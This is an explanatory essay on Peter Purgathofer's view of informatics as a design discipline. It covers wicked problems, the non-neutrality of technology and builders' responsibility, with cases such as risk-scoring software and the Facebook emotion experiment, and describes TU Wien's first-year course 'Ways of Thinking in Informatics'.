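# Peter Purgathofer on the Responsibility of Computer Scientists and Teaching Technology and Society

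## Peter Purgathofer and informatics as a design discipline

Peter Purgathofer is an associate professor at TU Wien, the technical university in Vienna, and works on interactive software design and the relation between computing and society. Purgathofer takes informatics, the continental European name for computer science, to include design and social questions as well as programming and mathematics. Purgathofer holds that people who build software shape the society that uses it and share responsibility for the consequences.

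Purgathofer has argued since at least 2004 that building software is a form of design, and designers help decide what the problem is. This claim is part of the case for holding computer scientists responsible. If programmers only carried out other people's plans, those people would bear most of the responsibility.

### Career

Purgathofer studied informatics in Vienna from 1982 to 1991, worked as a research assistant at the Technische Universität Berlin in 1992–93 and received his doctorate in Vienna in 1995, according to *Peter Purgathofer*, a short CV on the website of the European Forum Alpbach, an Austrian conference. He was then an assistant professor for ten years and became an associate professor in 2005.

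For most of those ten years Purgathofer was also a practising designer. By his own account, the uid-lab, which he founded and led in cooperation with the firm GP design partners, worked on Austrian and international projects between 1996 and 2004. Its clients included the Ars Electronica Center and the computing centre of the German savings banks. The lab later became a design business and then part of GP design partners. During the same period he wrote *Designlehren* (Purgathofer, 2003), a 322-page habilitation (the post-doctoral thesis that qualifies a scholar for a professorship in German-speaking countries). It covers the history, theory and practice of design methods, with interactive software as the main case.

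TU Wien's staff page (*Peter Purgathofer*) lists Purgathofer as an associate professor in the Human Computer Interaction unit, curriculum coordinator for a bachelor's and a master's programme in media informatics and related fields, and coordinator for data protection and privacy. His courses include "ways of thinking in informatics", which introduces first-year students to computing from several perspectives, and others on digital making and game-like design.

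The same page lists "informatics and society", the study of the social and political effects of computing, as a research area. Several universities founded chairs in the field in the early 1990s, but in 2012 the editors of FIfF-Kommunikation, the journal of a German association of socially concerned computer scientists, observed that many had been abolished or converted to other purposes. Purgathofer's contributions have sometimes been combative. They include a home-made Kindle scanner, built in 2013 to show that copy protection on digital media is futile, and what Purgathofer calls "strict opposition" to electronic voting.

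### The 2006 essay

In 2004 Purgathofer gave a talk titled "informatik ist eine gestaltungsdisziplin" ("informatics is a design discipline") at Dagstuhl, the German meeting centre for computer scientists. He returned to the subject in *Is informatics a design discipline?*, published in the journal *Poiesis & Praxis* in December 2006, and his answer was still that it should be.

The demand goes back at least to *The Art and Science of Designing Computer Artifacts* (Ehn, 1989), which criticised the hold of the natural-science tradition on how universities taught the design of computer systems. Purgathofer came to the question through the history of design methods, and rejects the belief that a team can break design into operations and set their order beforehand. Purgathofer argues that designers tried this and gave it up in practice and in theory, so software developers should not expect it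 to work for them.

Oberhammer's diploma thesis, *Der Entwurf interner und externer Softwareeigenschaften aus der Sicht aktueller Designtheorien* (2007), which Purgathofer supervised, retells this history, drawing partly on the habilitation. Early theorists treated design as rational problem-solving. In their view, the designer analyses the problem, puts together a solution, evaluates it and repeats the process if necessary. This assumes that the problem exists before work starts and that the solution follows almost mechanically from the analysis. The architect Christopher Alexander published an influential systematic method in 1964 but, as Oberhammer notes, harshly disowned it a few years later.

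Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught at Berkeley, challenged the assumption that the problem is given. They argued in 1973 that once a problem involves people and politics, its requirements contradict one another, no two cases are alike and nobody can describe the whole of it. Rittel's alternative was a structured argument in which participants take up an issue and try an answer, which raises new issues for the next round. Analysis cannot finish before synthesis starts, because people discover what the difficulties are by trying out solutions.

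The deepest criticism in Oberhammer's account comes from Henrik Gedenryd's 1998 dissertation in cognitive science at Lund University. Gedenryd traced the two-step scheme of analysis and synthesis back to Pappus, a mathematician of antiquity. In that scheme, a mathematician first works out which calculations will lead to the answer, then carries them out. Real mathematicians instead try calculations to see where they lead. Most lead nowhere, a few show part of the way, and by the time the route is clear, the mathematician has already done the calculations and only has to tidy them into a proof. Gedenryd concluded that Pappus had mistaken the structure of the finished proof for the structure of the work that produced it.

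The mistake matters for informatics because its training puts such weight on formal proof. Oberhammer repeats Gedenryd's example, a passage from 1986 in which two software engineers wish they could derive programs from requirements as one derives theorems from axioms. (The two, David Parnas and Paul Clements, knew perfectly well that no real project runs this way. They recommended writing the documentation as if it had.)

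In a passage that Oberhammer quotes, Purgathofer calls the design of an interactive system "a radically different 'beast'" from its technical implementation, and wants teams to keep design decisions as far as possible from the logic of implementation. This does not require them to finish designing before they start building. Builders learn from building, and many design problems turn up only then. Oberhammer takes the example of response time from the Swedish design researcher Jonas Löwgren. A slow program spoils the experience of using it, but its speed depends on the finished construction. It remains unclear how to separate two jobs that depend on each other, and Oberhammer reads Purgathofer as conceding this.

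The essay closes by proposing that informatics should understand itself as a design discipline, because otherwise it cannot really solve the problems of interaction design. Interaction design means shaping how people deal with a system and what they can do with it. Purgathofer adds in a note that architects have a culture of publicly criticising one another's buildings, and that informatics urgently needs a similar culture for interactive products.

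The historical premise is too strong. Motte (2008), in *A Review of the Fundamentals of Systematic Engineering Design Process Models*, described systematic process models as the mainstream of prescriptive procedures in engineering design. Motte reported that 20 to 25 per cent of the papers at the field's latest ICED conference cited the leading work, by Pahl and Beitz. Citations don't show that designers follow these models, but the models have clearly not been abandoned. Oberhammer, too, grants that industrial designers and film-makers separate design from construction and can deliver good work on time and within budget. The history therefore supports only the narrower claim that fixed sequences fit badly where people disagree about what the product is for, or find out only by using it. Much software is like that. Still, a method's popularity among designers is weak evidence of how well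 it works for programmers, and comparisons of actual projects would be better evidence. The question of fit is also still open, as Gross (2025), in *Interaction Research and Interaction Design in a Complex World*, found little literature on how the nature of a design situation influences the choice of methods.

### Wicked problems and problem framing

Rittel and Webber called the awkward cases wicked problems. These have no fixed definition and no final solution, and their formulation changes as people work on them. Tame problems are the opposite, though they can still be very hard. In *the tenth post where i finally talk about something other than chatgpt*, a later blog post that returns to the themes of the essay, Purgathofer gives the quadratic equation as an example of a tame problem and the four colour theorem as an example of a very hard one. In both, everyone can agree on what would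 count as an answer. "Wickedness in problems comes when you involve people", Purgathofer writes, adding that most problems in informatics involve people.

That last remark is imprecise. A sorting routine ultimately serves people, but its specification can be complete and its correctness provable. Oberhammer goes further and counts even the internal construction of software as wicked. The argument about responsibility requires only that in most projects the specification leaves some question open, usually where users interact with the program.

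Purgathofer does not think programmers solved this problem when they replaced the single pass from requirements to finished product with repeated cycles. The usual diagrams still divide each cycle into separate phases, and the team is not supposed to learn anything in one phase that upsets another. A programmer who discovers during implementation that the requirements are wrong is "either out of luck, or in a crisis". Purgathofer calls this iteration "domesticated" and contrasts it with a remark by Bryan Lawson, who studied how designers think, that problem and solution emerge together. In this view, each attempt changes the designer's understanding of the problem, and work stops when problem and solution are close enough for people to call the result a solution. Purgathofer ends the post unsure of having made a convincing case.

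Problem framing, or problem setting, means deciding what the problem is. Whoever frames a problem decides which facts are the trouble, whose trouble it is and what would count as an improvement. According to Lindell, of Mälardalen University in Sweden, this is where design differs from engineering, because engineers concentrate on solving problems and depend on agreement about goals, whereas designers see many possible futures for the same situation.

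A hypothetical clinic has 40 appointments a day. One in five patients does not turn up, so eight appointments go unused, and the manager orders software to deal with the problem.

Suppose the developers take the problem to be idle doctors. The obvious remedy is overbooking, so the program gives out 50 appointments for the 40 places, and on average 40 patients arrive. But if patients miss appointments independently of one another, more than 40 will arrive on about 44 per cent of days, and some of them will wait for hours or go home. The program keeps the doctors busy and meets its specification, but patients lose time, and those who also lose wages while they wait are hurt most.

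Now suppose the developers take the problem to be that eight people a day go without treatment. They talk to the patients and may learn that several had tried to cancel but could not get through by phone. They then build a cancellation page and a waiting list that offers each free place to the next person. The doctors also gain from this, though probably less than from overbooking, and the waiting room stays calm. Or the developers may learn that the clinic opens only during working hours. The solution is then to open in the evening, which a software firm has little reason to suggest because it requires no software.

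All these projects start from the same eight empty appointments. The choice of project determines who benefits, and the developers make it, or accept it from the manager, before anyone writes code. Testing will not reveal this choice, because the tests check the program against the frame the team has already adopted. The overbooking program is a small example of the non-neutrality thesis, the claim that a technology's design favours some uses, values or groups before anyone decides how to use it.

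### From open requirements to responsibility

A programmer who received complete requirements would have a decent defence against complaints from the patients in the waiting room, because the manager specified overbooking and the program does what was specified. That defence is much weaker if the requirements take shape partly during the work, because the developers chose whom to ask, may or may not have noticed what was happening with the telephone, and decided whether to tell the manager about it.

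Purgathofer's 2006 conclusion was about what kind of discipline informatics should be. In the abstract, Purgathofer based it on the need to solve the problems of interaction design, not on the ethics of the people who work on them. The idea that builders are responsible for their choices is an inference from the essay's account of design. Purgathofer later addressed this subject directly. The keynote "the values of UX" (user experience), announced for a designers' meeting in Graz in November 2017, was about designers' responsibilities, with algorithms as their newest material.

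Rittel had made the connection long before. According to the list of properties of wicked problems that Aalto University uses in its teaching, people explain such a problem based on their own world view, and whoever tries to solve it has "no right to be wrong" and is fully responsible for the consequences. The list also describes solving a wicked problem as a one-shot operation with no room for trial and error. This conflicts with Purgathofer's view that wicked problems demand a great deal of trial and error and that code is the ideal material for it, since programmers can change a program and run it again as often as they like.

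Both can be right if they refer to different stages. Before release, a mistake wastes an afternoon of the developers' time. Once the clinic is using the system, every trial is run on patients, who can't get back a day they lose. Developers are almost the only people who can experiment early, when mistakes do less harm, and that is a better reason to hold them accountable than the mere fact that they made choices.

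Developers make choices in their work, but design theory does not establish that they must answer for them. That conclusion also requires a moral premise, roughly that people are responsible for effects they could have foreseen and had the power to change. The junior programmer at the clinic's contractor may have known about the telephone but had no say in the matter, while the head of the project may have had full say but never asked about it.

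## Why technology is not neutral and what its builders answer for

The argument for holding builders responsible is that their design choices favour some values and people over others, and that they can foresee some of the effects. If people are responsible for foreseeable effects they could have changed, then builders share responsibility for what their systems do.

The claim about choices comes from Purgathofer's account of design as problem framing. The conclusion appears in *Ways of Thinking in Informatics* (Frauenberger and Purgathofer, 2019), an article about the first-year course in Vienna. Frauenberger and Purgathofer write that technologists "can no longer pretend they only solve tech problems", because most of their products are "essentially social interventions". That is, a product changes how people deal with one another, whether or not its makers meant it to. They assert the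 conclusion without deriving it, so the chain of premises is an inference from their article and Purgathofer's other work.

### Choices that favour some people over others

The argument rests mainly on the claim that technology is not neutral. Purgathofer's 2013 Kindle scanner was a protest against a design that favours some uses over others. In 2002 Jeff Bezos, then head of Amazon, wrote to the Authors Guild that people who buy a book also buy the right to resell it, lend it or give it away. According to Geek Native, Purgathofer quoted this letter and objected that Amazon then built a device that violates it. Copy protection stops readers from passing on an e-book as they would a paperback. It restricts someone who wants to lend a novel to a friend just as much as someone who wants to sell a thousand copies.

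The scanner gets around the Kindle's copy protection by photographing each page. A Lego robot presses the Kindle's page button and then the space bar of a Mac, whose camera photographs the Kindle's screen, and an online service converts the pictures to text. In *How a Man in Austria Used Legos to Hack Amazon's Kindle E-Book Security*, Purgathofer tells Arik Hesseldahl that he loves e-books but that the buyer "isn't even an owner anymore but rather a licensee". He had scanned only one book and shared it with nobody. Ubergizmo (2013) quotes him describing the scanner as an art installation and a private project, separate from his university work.

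A Lego robot can defeat copy protection, so the design does not determine what people do. But very few readers will build a robot to lend a novel. The claim that technology is not neutral requires only that design makes some uses easy and others so laborious that most people give up.

In the Graz keynote of 2017, Purgathofer applied the same thinking to software used to sort and judge people. In *The Values of UX*, he predicted that algorithms would become the most important material for user experience designers. One slide has the line "Every algorithmic bias is there for a reason", which suggests that someone can trace the bias to a cause. Algorithmic bias is systematic unfairness in a system's results that comes from its data, design or use. The slides give examples with little commentary. One is a pair of Google image searches, for "professional" and "unprofessional" hairstyles for work,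 which had become notorious because the second returned mostly pictures of Black women. Another is a database for testing face recognition that, according to the slide, holds 16,128 pictures of only ten faces, so a program can do very well on it and still do badly on other people's faces.

The most serious example is software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Purgathofer quoted an analysis of Northpointe's widely used product. Black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly classified as a higher risk of violent reoffending, and the program wrongly rated white reoffenders as low-risk 63.2 per cent more often than Black reoffenders.

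Such figures don't by themselves show that a programmer made a mistake. Suppose a program labels 1,000 defendants from each of two groups as high-risk or low-risk, and 50 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B go on to reoffend. In both groups, 60 per cent of the people labelled high-risk reoffend, as do 20 per cent of those labelled low-risk. The label therefore means the same thing for both groups, which seems fair. But for these numbers to hold, the program must label 750 people in group A high-risk and only 250 in group B. Of the 500 people in group A who never reoffend, 300 (60 per cent) are labelled high-risk, compared with 100 of the 700 (14 per cent) in group B. The programmer could even out these error rates, but then the label would mean different things for the two groups. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates and the program makes mistakes, it cannot be fair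 in both senses, so somebody has to choose between them.

This gives a precise meaning to Frauenberger and Purgathofer's warning against treating algorithms and data as objective. They argue that both usually contain bias and make it worse. A judge who takes the risk score for a measurement, like a temperature, will not ask which kind of fairness its makers preferred. Purgathofer's slides also quote the Denver Manifesto, which came out of a workshop he and Frauenberger helped organise. Its signatories want designers to consider "whose values are included" and how to settle conflicts between values.

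Many people in the industry disagree. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has held that technology is neutral and people are not. This position is rare among philosophers, and its main defender is Pitt (2014), in *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill*. According to Peter Remmers's review of the debate in the yearbook *Autonomie und Unheimlichkeit* (eds. Friedrich, Gehring et al., 2020), Pitt argues that if an artefact embodied a value, an observer would have to be able to detect the value physically in it, and nobody can. Pitt also attacks a favourite example of the other side. The political theorist Langdon Winner had read the low bridges over Long Island's parkways as a means of keeping out buses, and with them poor and Black New Yorkers. Pitt cites an article in which Woolgar and Cooper count this story among the field's "urban legends".

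Remmers is not convinced, because the argument about physical detection would cast doubt on any talk of values. In the same volume as Pitt, Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes propose an alternative, roughly that an artefact embodies a value if people designed it to serve that value and it does so when used properly. This account covers intended values but not the face database, since presumably nobody wanted a program that fails on most faces.

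A simpler reply is that the argument for responsibility doesn't require things to contain values. A step at a shop door keeps out wheelchair users wherever values are located, and somebody chose to have a step. If Pitt is right that only people have values, the people who designed the entrance still have them. None of these replies is Purgathofer's. The neutrality view is still partly right, because the more uses a design leaves open, the less its maker has decided for other people. A kitchen knife favours cutting over stirring but little that matters morally, and the same is true of a sorting routine or a text editor.

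### What builders can foresee

Some builders know what they are doing. In his Graz keynote, Purgathofer quoted remarks by Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, that had appeared two days earlier. Parker described the site as exploiting a weakness in human psychology and said its inventors "understood this consciously. And we did it anyway." Builders also know things that outsiders cannot find out. Purgathofer drew the algorithm as a black box behind non-disclosure agreements, trade secrets, patents and deliberate obfuscation. If only insiders can see how a system works, some harms will be found early only if those insiders look for them.

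Purgathofer's opposition to electronic voting is an example of such foresight. In May 2009 Austria allowed internet voting for the first time, in the elections to the national students' union. By then Purgathofer had supervised Ondrisek's *Sicherheit elektronischer Wahlen* (2008), a dissertation on how to assess and improve the security of e-voting systems. The newspaper of KPÖ Graz, the city's Communist party, reported Purgathofer's objections that nobody can ever rule out software errors and that the systems are open to manipulation. *Statement on e-voting* (2009), by FSINF, which represents TU Wien's informatics students, added that nobody could guarantee that people who voted from home did so without pressure from others, a weakness that postal voting shares.

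Ruling on complaints about the election in *V 85-96/11-15* (2011), the Constitutional Court declared the e-voting invalid. In the passage quoted by the Austrian magazine Kontrast.at, the court reasoned that every voter can check that the rules are kept in a conventional election, whereas checking an electronic one takes technical expertise that most voters lack. Even flawless software would have failed this test. E-voting shifts the power to check an election from voters to experts, whoever wins, which makes it a better example of non-neutrality than many biased programs.

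As an example of foresight, the case is more mixed. The political scientist Peter Filzmaier had made almost exactly the court's point in the same newspaper article, so people did foresee the decisive flaw. But the objections that the newspaper attributed to Purgathofer were different, and the court's ruling did not depend on them. Purgathofer also joined an effort to find other, more interesting forms of online participation, "to offset" his opposition, as he put it.

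Successful predictions are easy to find in hindsight. In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general difficulty of foreseeing a technology's effects in time to change it. While a technology is new, people can still change it easily, but they don't know what it will do. By the time they know, it is so entrenched that change is slow and expensive. This problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, challenges the argument that builders are responsible for their technology's effects, because they rarely have the knowledge and the power to change things at the same time.

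The best-known reply comes from responsible research and innovation (RRI), a framework that Frauenberger and Purgathofer teach but did not invent. Owen, Stilgoe and colleagues, in *A Framework for Responsible Innovation*, give it four dimensions: anticipatory, reflective, deliberative and responsive. Anticipation means considering plausible effects, including unwelcome ones, but does not require a correct forecast. For the clinic that overbooks its appointments, developers would work out before the release how often too many patients will turn up. Reflection means examining their own aims and assumptions, such as that the problem is idle doctors. Deliberation requires them to involve the people affected, in this case by calling the patients who missed appointments and listening to what they say about the telephone.

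Responsiveness means changing the project in light of all this. In *Towards a Framework for Responsible Innovation*, Owen (2014) describes the other three as feeding into it, and calls for it from institutions and politicians as well as individuals. Responsiveness is also the only one of the four that eases Collingridge's dilemma, because it replaces the duty to predict with a duty to keep watching and to keep the system easy to change. Collingridge similarly advised favoring decisions that people can correct later.

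The reply works well for software that its makers can update every week. It works less well once other people have built on a system or a business depends on it, because changing it is then almost impossible commercially, even if it is technically easy. A company can also hold workshops and publish its reflections without changing anything. Owen and colleagues admit that "responsible innovation" is unclear both as a concept and in practice. Still, the dilemma excuses builders only for effects that nobody could reasonably have expected, so it does not excuse a team that never rang the patients.

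### The Facebook experiment and three moral theories

Frauenberger and Purgathofer reject scientists' traditional excuse that they only produce knowledge and others decide how to use it. To say "I was just the scientist", they write, "will not be good enough". Their course tests this point on a controversial experiment at Facebook, in which the scientists' role went beyond producing knowledge.

Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) tested whether emotions spread online without direct contact between people. For one week in January 2012, they altered the News Feed (the stream of friends' posts) for 689,003 people who used Facebook in English. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word. One group saw fewer positive posts and another saw fewer negative ones. Each such post had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of being left out on a given viewing,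 depending on the user's ID, though it stayed on the friend's own page. Because 46.8 per cent of all posts contained positive words and only 22.4 per cent contained negative ones, each group needed its own control group, which lost a matching share of posts at random.

Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words they wrote was 0.1 percentage points lower and the share of negative words 0.04 points higher. Among those who saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words was 0.07 points lower and the share of positive words 0.06 points higher. These effects are tiny, since participants wrote about 200 words each that week and the largest effect amounts to about one fewer positive word for every five people. The researchers replied that at Facebook's scale even the smallest effect would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013.

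Kramer and colleagues concluded that moods had spread, but they measured vocabulary, and people may adjust their tone to the company they are in without feeling any different. The researchers answered that mimicry alone cannot explain why people who saw fewer negative posts also wrote more positive words. That is a fair point against simple copying of words, but it doesn't establish that moods changed.

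Frauenberger and Purgathofer report that ethical judgments of the study change depending on the moral theory used, but they do not include those judgments. The later debate provides material for working them out.

A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, could reasonably defend or condemn the study. The small average harm and the importance of the question seem to favour it, since the harm was close to nothing and many people worried about what Facebook did to its users' moods. However, the researchers learned how small the effect was only by running the experiment, and the average doesn't show much about how it affected the few people who were already in a bad way. Their paper mentions no attempt to screen those people out. In Graz, Purgathofer gave "the vulnerable user" a heading of its own. The outcry had results too. According to *Emotional Contagion*, a section of Matthew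 Salganik's textbook *Bit by Bit*, it may have helped to bring about an ethical review process at Facebook, but companies may also have learned from it to run such experiments without publishing them.

Deontologists hold that some duties bind whatever the results. In the *Activities* for the same book, Salganik quotes an objection by Kleinsman and Buckley that people have "a right not to be experimented on without our knowledge and consent". On this view, the size of the effect does not matter, just as stealing a small sum is still stealing. Kramer and colleagues maintained that users had consented by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy. That defence is weak, because a person who agrees to general terms when opening an account has not learned that an experiment exists. But websites constantly test different versions on their users, and a right that forbids every such trial would forbid a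 test of two button colours. Deontologists therefore need a narrower rule, perhaps that nobody may set out to alter people's emotions without asking them.

A virtue ethicist would ask what a person of good character would have done in the researchers' place. Facebook's Adam Kramer gave a sympathetic motive, quoted in The New York Times' *Facebook Tinkers With Users' Emotions in News Feed Experiment* (2014): "we care about the emotional impact of Facebook". His team had worried that friends' happy posts might make people feel left out, and that gloomy ones might drive them away from the site. The second worry is commercial, though it can coexist with the first. A caring and honest person would probably have told users about the experiment, or at least let them refuse.

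The theories disagree about whether the study was wrong, but each gives a reason to have offered users a way out, and none excuses the researchers because they were only doing science. Much of the public dispute was about Facebook itself. In *Unexpected expectations*, Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler (2019) analysed readers' comments on news articles about the study and found fundamental disagreement over what Facebook is and what relationship users should have with it. People who regard the News Feed as a company's product will see an ordinary product test, while those who regard it as a line to friends will see something like tampering with their mail. Facebook was already selecting posts before the experiment, which replaced one selection with another. Kramer and colleagues explain that Facebook uses a ranking algorithm to select the posts people see, and keeps adjusting it to show them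 what they will find relevant and engaging.

### Many hands and limited power

The study also illustrates what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that nobody seems to answer for it. Verma (2014), the journal's editor-in-chief, explained in an expression of concern that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the federal rules on human subjects. Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, decided that its own review programme did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. The journal's policy was to follow the federal rules, but these did not rule out using data that Facebook had already collected, so the editors published the study. Each institution could defend its reading of its own rules, and none had to decide whether the 689,003 people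 should have been asked for their consent.

This is an objection to the step from foreseeable effects to personal responsibility, and Purgathofer uses the word "responsibility" too generally to answer it. A better answer, which is not Purgathofer's, starts from the fact that each person's responsibility does not shrink just because more people are involved. If three people watch a child fall into a pond and any of them could pull the child out, each is fully to blame for standing by. In software, however, it often takes several people to prevent the harm, and then assigning the job beforehand is more useful than blaming people afterwards. Someone has to have the task of asking about consent and the authority to stop the experiment, and designing an organisation without such a person is also a design choice.

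Employees can object that they have no such authority. Alexander von Gernler (2020) offered one reply in *Geschlossene Gesellschaft*, published in FIfF-Kommunikation. He noted that informaticians could choose among well-paid jobs and expected this to last for a long time. He argued that this position gave them a duty to explain to their fellow citizens the technologies that have changed so much. People who can easily find other work can indeed refuse some of it. But the argument depends on the job market, which has since become much harder for beginners, and it never applied well to people whose visas depended on their employer.

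More plausibly, responsibility grows with power. The head of a project is responsible for the decision, while a junior programmer is responsible for telling what they know to somebody who can act on it. Refusing to take part becomes a duty only when the harm is grave. An awkward consequence is that companies can reduce their employees' responsibility by keeping them powerless, although that responsibility then shifts to the managers.

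Purgathofer's two cases do not test this. He opposed e-voting as a university professor and built the scanner as a private person, against a company that did not employ him. Even so, he told Hesseldahl that he had kept the scanned book to himself because sharing it "would get me in deep trouble". A programmer at Amazon who disliked copy protection would have risked their job by refusing to work on it, and the company would probably have given the task to someone else.

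## Teaching first-year students to see computing from several perspectives

"Ways of Thinking in Informatics", a course that Purgathofer developed with Frauenberger at TU Wien, aims to train students from their first semester to notice problems, since junior programmers can only report the problems they notice. It has been compulsory for first-year informatics students since autumn 2017. The course presents each way of thinking, such as mathematical, design or responsible thinking, as a perspective with its own questions and methods.

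### Premise and origins

Frauenberger and Purgathofer hold that computer science is inherently social and that nobody can meaningfully separate its social aspects from the rest. They therefore deny that their course is about the social side of computing, and they teach cryptography and complexity theory together with privacy and the historical role of women in programming.

Taken literally, the premise is too strong for material such as sorting routines. But to justify the course, it is enough to claim that students who are taught ethics late and separately will see it as optional. Frauenberger and Purgathofer cite a 2010 survey in which Goldweber and colleagues found that most institutions taught these topics narrowly, fairly late and apart from other subjects. The Vienna course comes early and includes technical material, but it is still a separate course, so lecturers in other subjects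 can leave the social questions to it.

Its model was an introductory course at Berkeley, "The Beauty and Joy of Computing", which teaches the field's big ideas and the main practices of computational thinking. Computational thinking means formulating problems so that a computer can help solve them. The Vienna teachers thought this covered only part of the field. Purgathofer criticised it more sharply in a March 2024 talk, also called *Ways of Thinking in Informatics*, for the University of Vienna's teacher-training centre. In the abstract he counts computational thinking among the "educational buzzterms" and remarks that informatics seems happy to have found its "assumed" core there. He wants the field to return to its roots and acknowledge how many disciplines it draws on.

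In the hypothetical clinic with the unused appointments, computational thinking helps a developer work out how many extra appointments to give out, but provides no particular reason to ask why patients stay away. Defenders of computational thinking as the core of the field could answer that a core need not be the whole. Architects also design and doctors also face ethical questions, whereas putting problems into a form that a computer can handle is the informatician's speciality. That may be what makes the field distinctive, but it is a poor guide to what beginners should learn, because they will have to do the rest of the job too.

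Frauenberger and Purgathofer present the course as a response to the Denver Manifesto, though the manifesto can hardly have been its origin. They spent a year on the syllabus before the first lecture in autumn 2017, so they were already at work when the workshop behind the manifesto took place that May at CHI, the main conference for researchers in human-computer interaction. In the workshop announcement, *Values in computing* (2017), the organisers complained that decision-makers often dismiss values such as social justice for lack of measurable "evidence", while commercial success and academic prestige are easier to quantify. The manifesto called on universities to teach future researchers and practitioners to reflect critically on their moral positions and their contribution to society, as well as to write software.

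In *Taking Action in a Changing World*, a collection of personal accounts by Light, Frauenberger and colleagues (2018), Frauenberger wrote that he sensed an "activist undercurrent" in Denver, at a conference that usually avoided taking political sides. The line about having been "just the scientist", which the article on the course repeats, comes from his contribution. He gave historical reasons. People in the Enlightenment hoped that science would make the world fairer, but the industrial revolution replaced old inequalities of power with new ones, and in the First World War technical progress became the key to mass killing.

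### The ten ways of thinking

The 2019 article lists ten ways of thinking in roughly historical order. The course opens with pre-scientific thinking, illustrated by alchemy, and then moves to scientific thinking, where students learn about experiments from Galileo's falling balls to Fitts's law, a formula for how long people take to point at a target. They also learn that a researcher's philosophical position limits the questions the researcher can ask.

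Mathematics makes up a quarter of first-year credits in most of the faculty's programmes, and Frauenberger and Purgathofer think exercises and tests obscure its ideas. Their chapter on mathematical thinking explains what abstraction, recursion and above all proof are good for. Testing a sorting routine on a million lists gives evidence that it works, whereas a proof covers every possible list. However, somebody must first strip the problem of its contradictions and interdependencies. The calculation for the overbooked clinic, for example, relied on patients missing appointments independently of one another, which they don't do on a day of heavy snow.

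To teach computational thinking, the lecturers write a program in front of the class to explain the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it and offers the contestant the remaining one. Most people think switching makes no difference. Running the program thousands of times provides strong evidence that switching wins about two-thirds of the time. Reading the code is better still, because it shows that a contestant who switches loses only if the first choice was right, which happens one time in three. Students learn from this that people can use code to record knowledge and even to argue.

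The chapter on design thinking, Purgathofer's own subject, draws on Lawson and Gedenryd. Students appreciate well-designed products, usually Apple's, but struggle with the idea that most problems are not given in advance, because it calls into question the methods they came to learn. The next chapter, on creative thinking, describes how many engineers pride themselves on seeing at once whether an idea is feasible, a habit that can kill a good idea before anyone has explored it.

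The chapter on critical thinking covers cognitive biases and logical fallacies, which students look for in their own reasoning and in one another's. It then covers algorithmic bias, since people who distrust their own judgement may be tempted to trust a computer's. The article cites the psychologist Daniel Willingham, who argued in 2007 that critical thinking is not a general skill, and that people reason well about subjects they know but often fail to carry the skill over to others. If Willingham is right, the first semester is an awkward time to teach it, because students know little informatics yet. Frauenberger and Purgathofer hope the course will give students mental "shelves or drawers" for what they learn later. This is plausible for terms and concepts, but less so for the habit of thinking critically.

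In the first year, economic thinking covered only start-up culture and its vocabulary. Responsible thinking includes the three moral theories, the Facebook experiment, RRI and research ethics. Its cases include the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated.

In the chapter on criminal thinking, students look at a system as an attacker would. Any small bug may let someone in, but the lecturers follow the security expert Bruce Schneier and treat security as a matter of psychology as well as technology. An attacker who cannot break a password may persuade an employee to reveal it, and a student who examines only the code will miss that weakness. Another of the course's examples is the use of social network data to aim advertisements at vulnerable teenagers, which requires no break-in. "Criminal" is a loose word for this, but students still need to ask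 what harm someone could do with a feature that works as intended.

Every chapter addresses the history of computing, computers and society, and gender and diversity. Every week the class discusses the "best and worst of informatics" in the news, using the perspectives it has covered so far.

The list has since changed. TU Wien's project page for the online version, *MOOC "Denkweisen der Informatik"*, lists nine chapters. Pre-scientific and economic thinking are no longer included, and policy thinking is new. Purgathofer also spoke of nine traditions in his 2024 talk. The two teachers never considered their list complete and encouraged others to draw up different ones.

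### One system from three perspectives

In the final assignment, students examine one technology from several perspectives. Suppose it is a pair of glasses that recognises faces and shows the wearer the name of anyone they look at.

One student takes the mathematical perspective. If the glasses compare each face with photographs of a city's million residents, and wrongly report a match once in 100,000 comparisons, each glance will produce about ten wrong names, which makes the product useless despite its seemingly tiny error rate. This calculation uses the same error rate for every face, but real systems make more mistakes with some groups of people than with others.

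Another student, thinking as a designer, asks what problem the glasses are meant to solve. If it is the embarrassment of forgetting an acquaintance's name, the glasses only need to recognise people the wearer knows. With 300 acquaintances stored, they would show a wrong name about once in every 330 glances. Reframing the problem this way removes most of the mathematical difficulty, and strangers seem to keep their anonymity.

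The student who thinks like a criminal will see that someone hunting for a former partner in hiding could load an old photograph and let the glasses scan the crowd at a railway station. The group might therefore decide that the glasses may store a person's face only after that person has agreed on their own phone. That protects the former partner but makes the glasses much less useful to a person with dementia, who may need them most and whose old friends may not all have smartphones. The students have to argue about that conflict, because none of the three perspectives settles it.

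### Assessment and first-year results

The group project counts for 35 per cent of the grade. Teams of three or four work on a speculative video about technology, and each member analyses it through one way of thinking, using guiding questions. The team then discusses where the perspectives agree and conflict, writes a joint paper and talks it over with a tutor.

The other 65 per cent comes from students' individual work and the quality of their reviews. Most chapters have an assignment with a choice of exercises, which students complete in stages. They may read scientific articles, conduct interviews, design an infographic or play a learning game, and they finish by reflecting on what they learned. Other students review the work, and neither author nor reviewer knows who the other is. Purgathofer had long wanted informatics to adopt the architects' culture of public criticism, and the reviews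 give beginners some practice in criticising work. Anonymity probably makes the students franker, but architects have to defend their criticism under their own names.

In the first year, 193 of 845 students (23 per cent) failed. All of them dropped out during the semester, so everyone who completed the work passed. Some presumably left the university or changed subject, so the failure rate is weak evidence about the course.

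Frauenberger and Purgathofer give several enrolment figures, which count different groups. The faculty takes in 580 new students a year, but the course expects 700 to 1,000 because students from other programmes register and some people repeat it. For the first run, they report that they introduced the course to "over 960" bachelor students and that "over 800" registered, and they base the failure rate on 845. They do not explain the difference between 960 and 845, but it may be due to people who came at the start and never took part. If so, the 652 who passed were 77 per cent of the participants but only 68 per cent of those who began.

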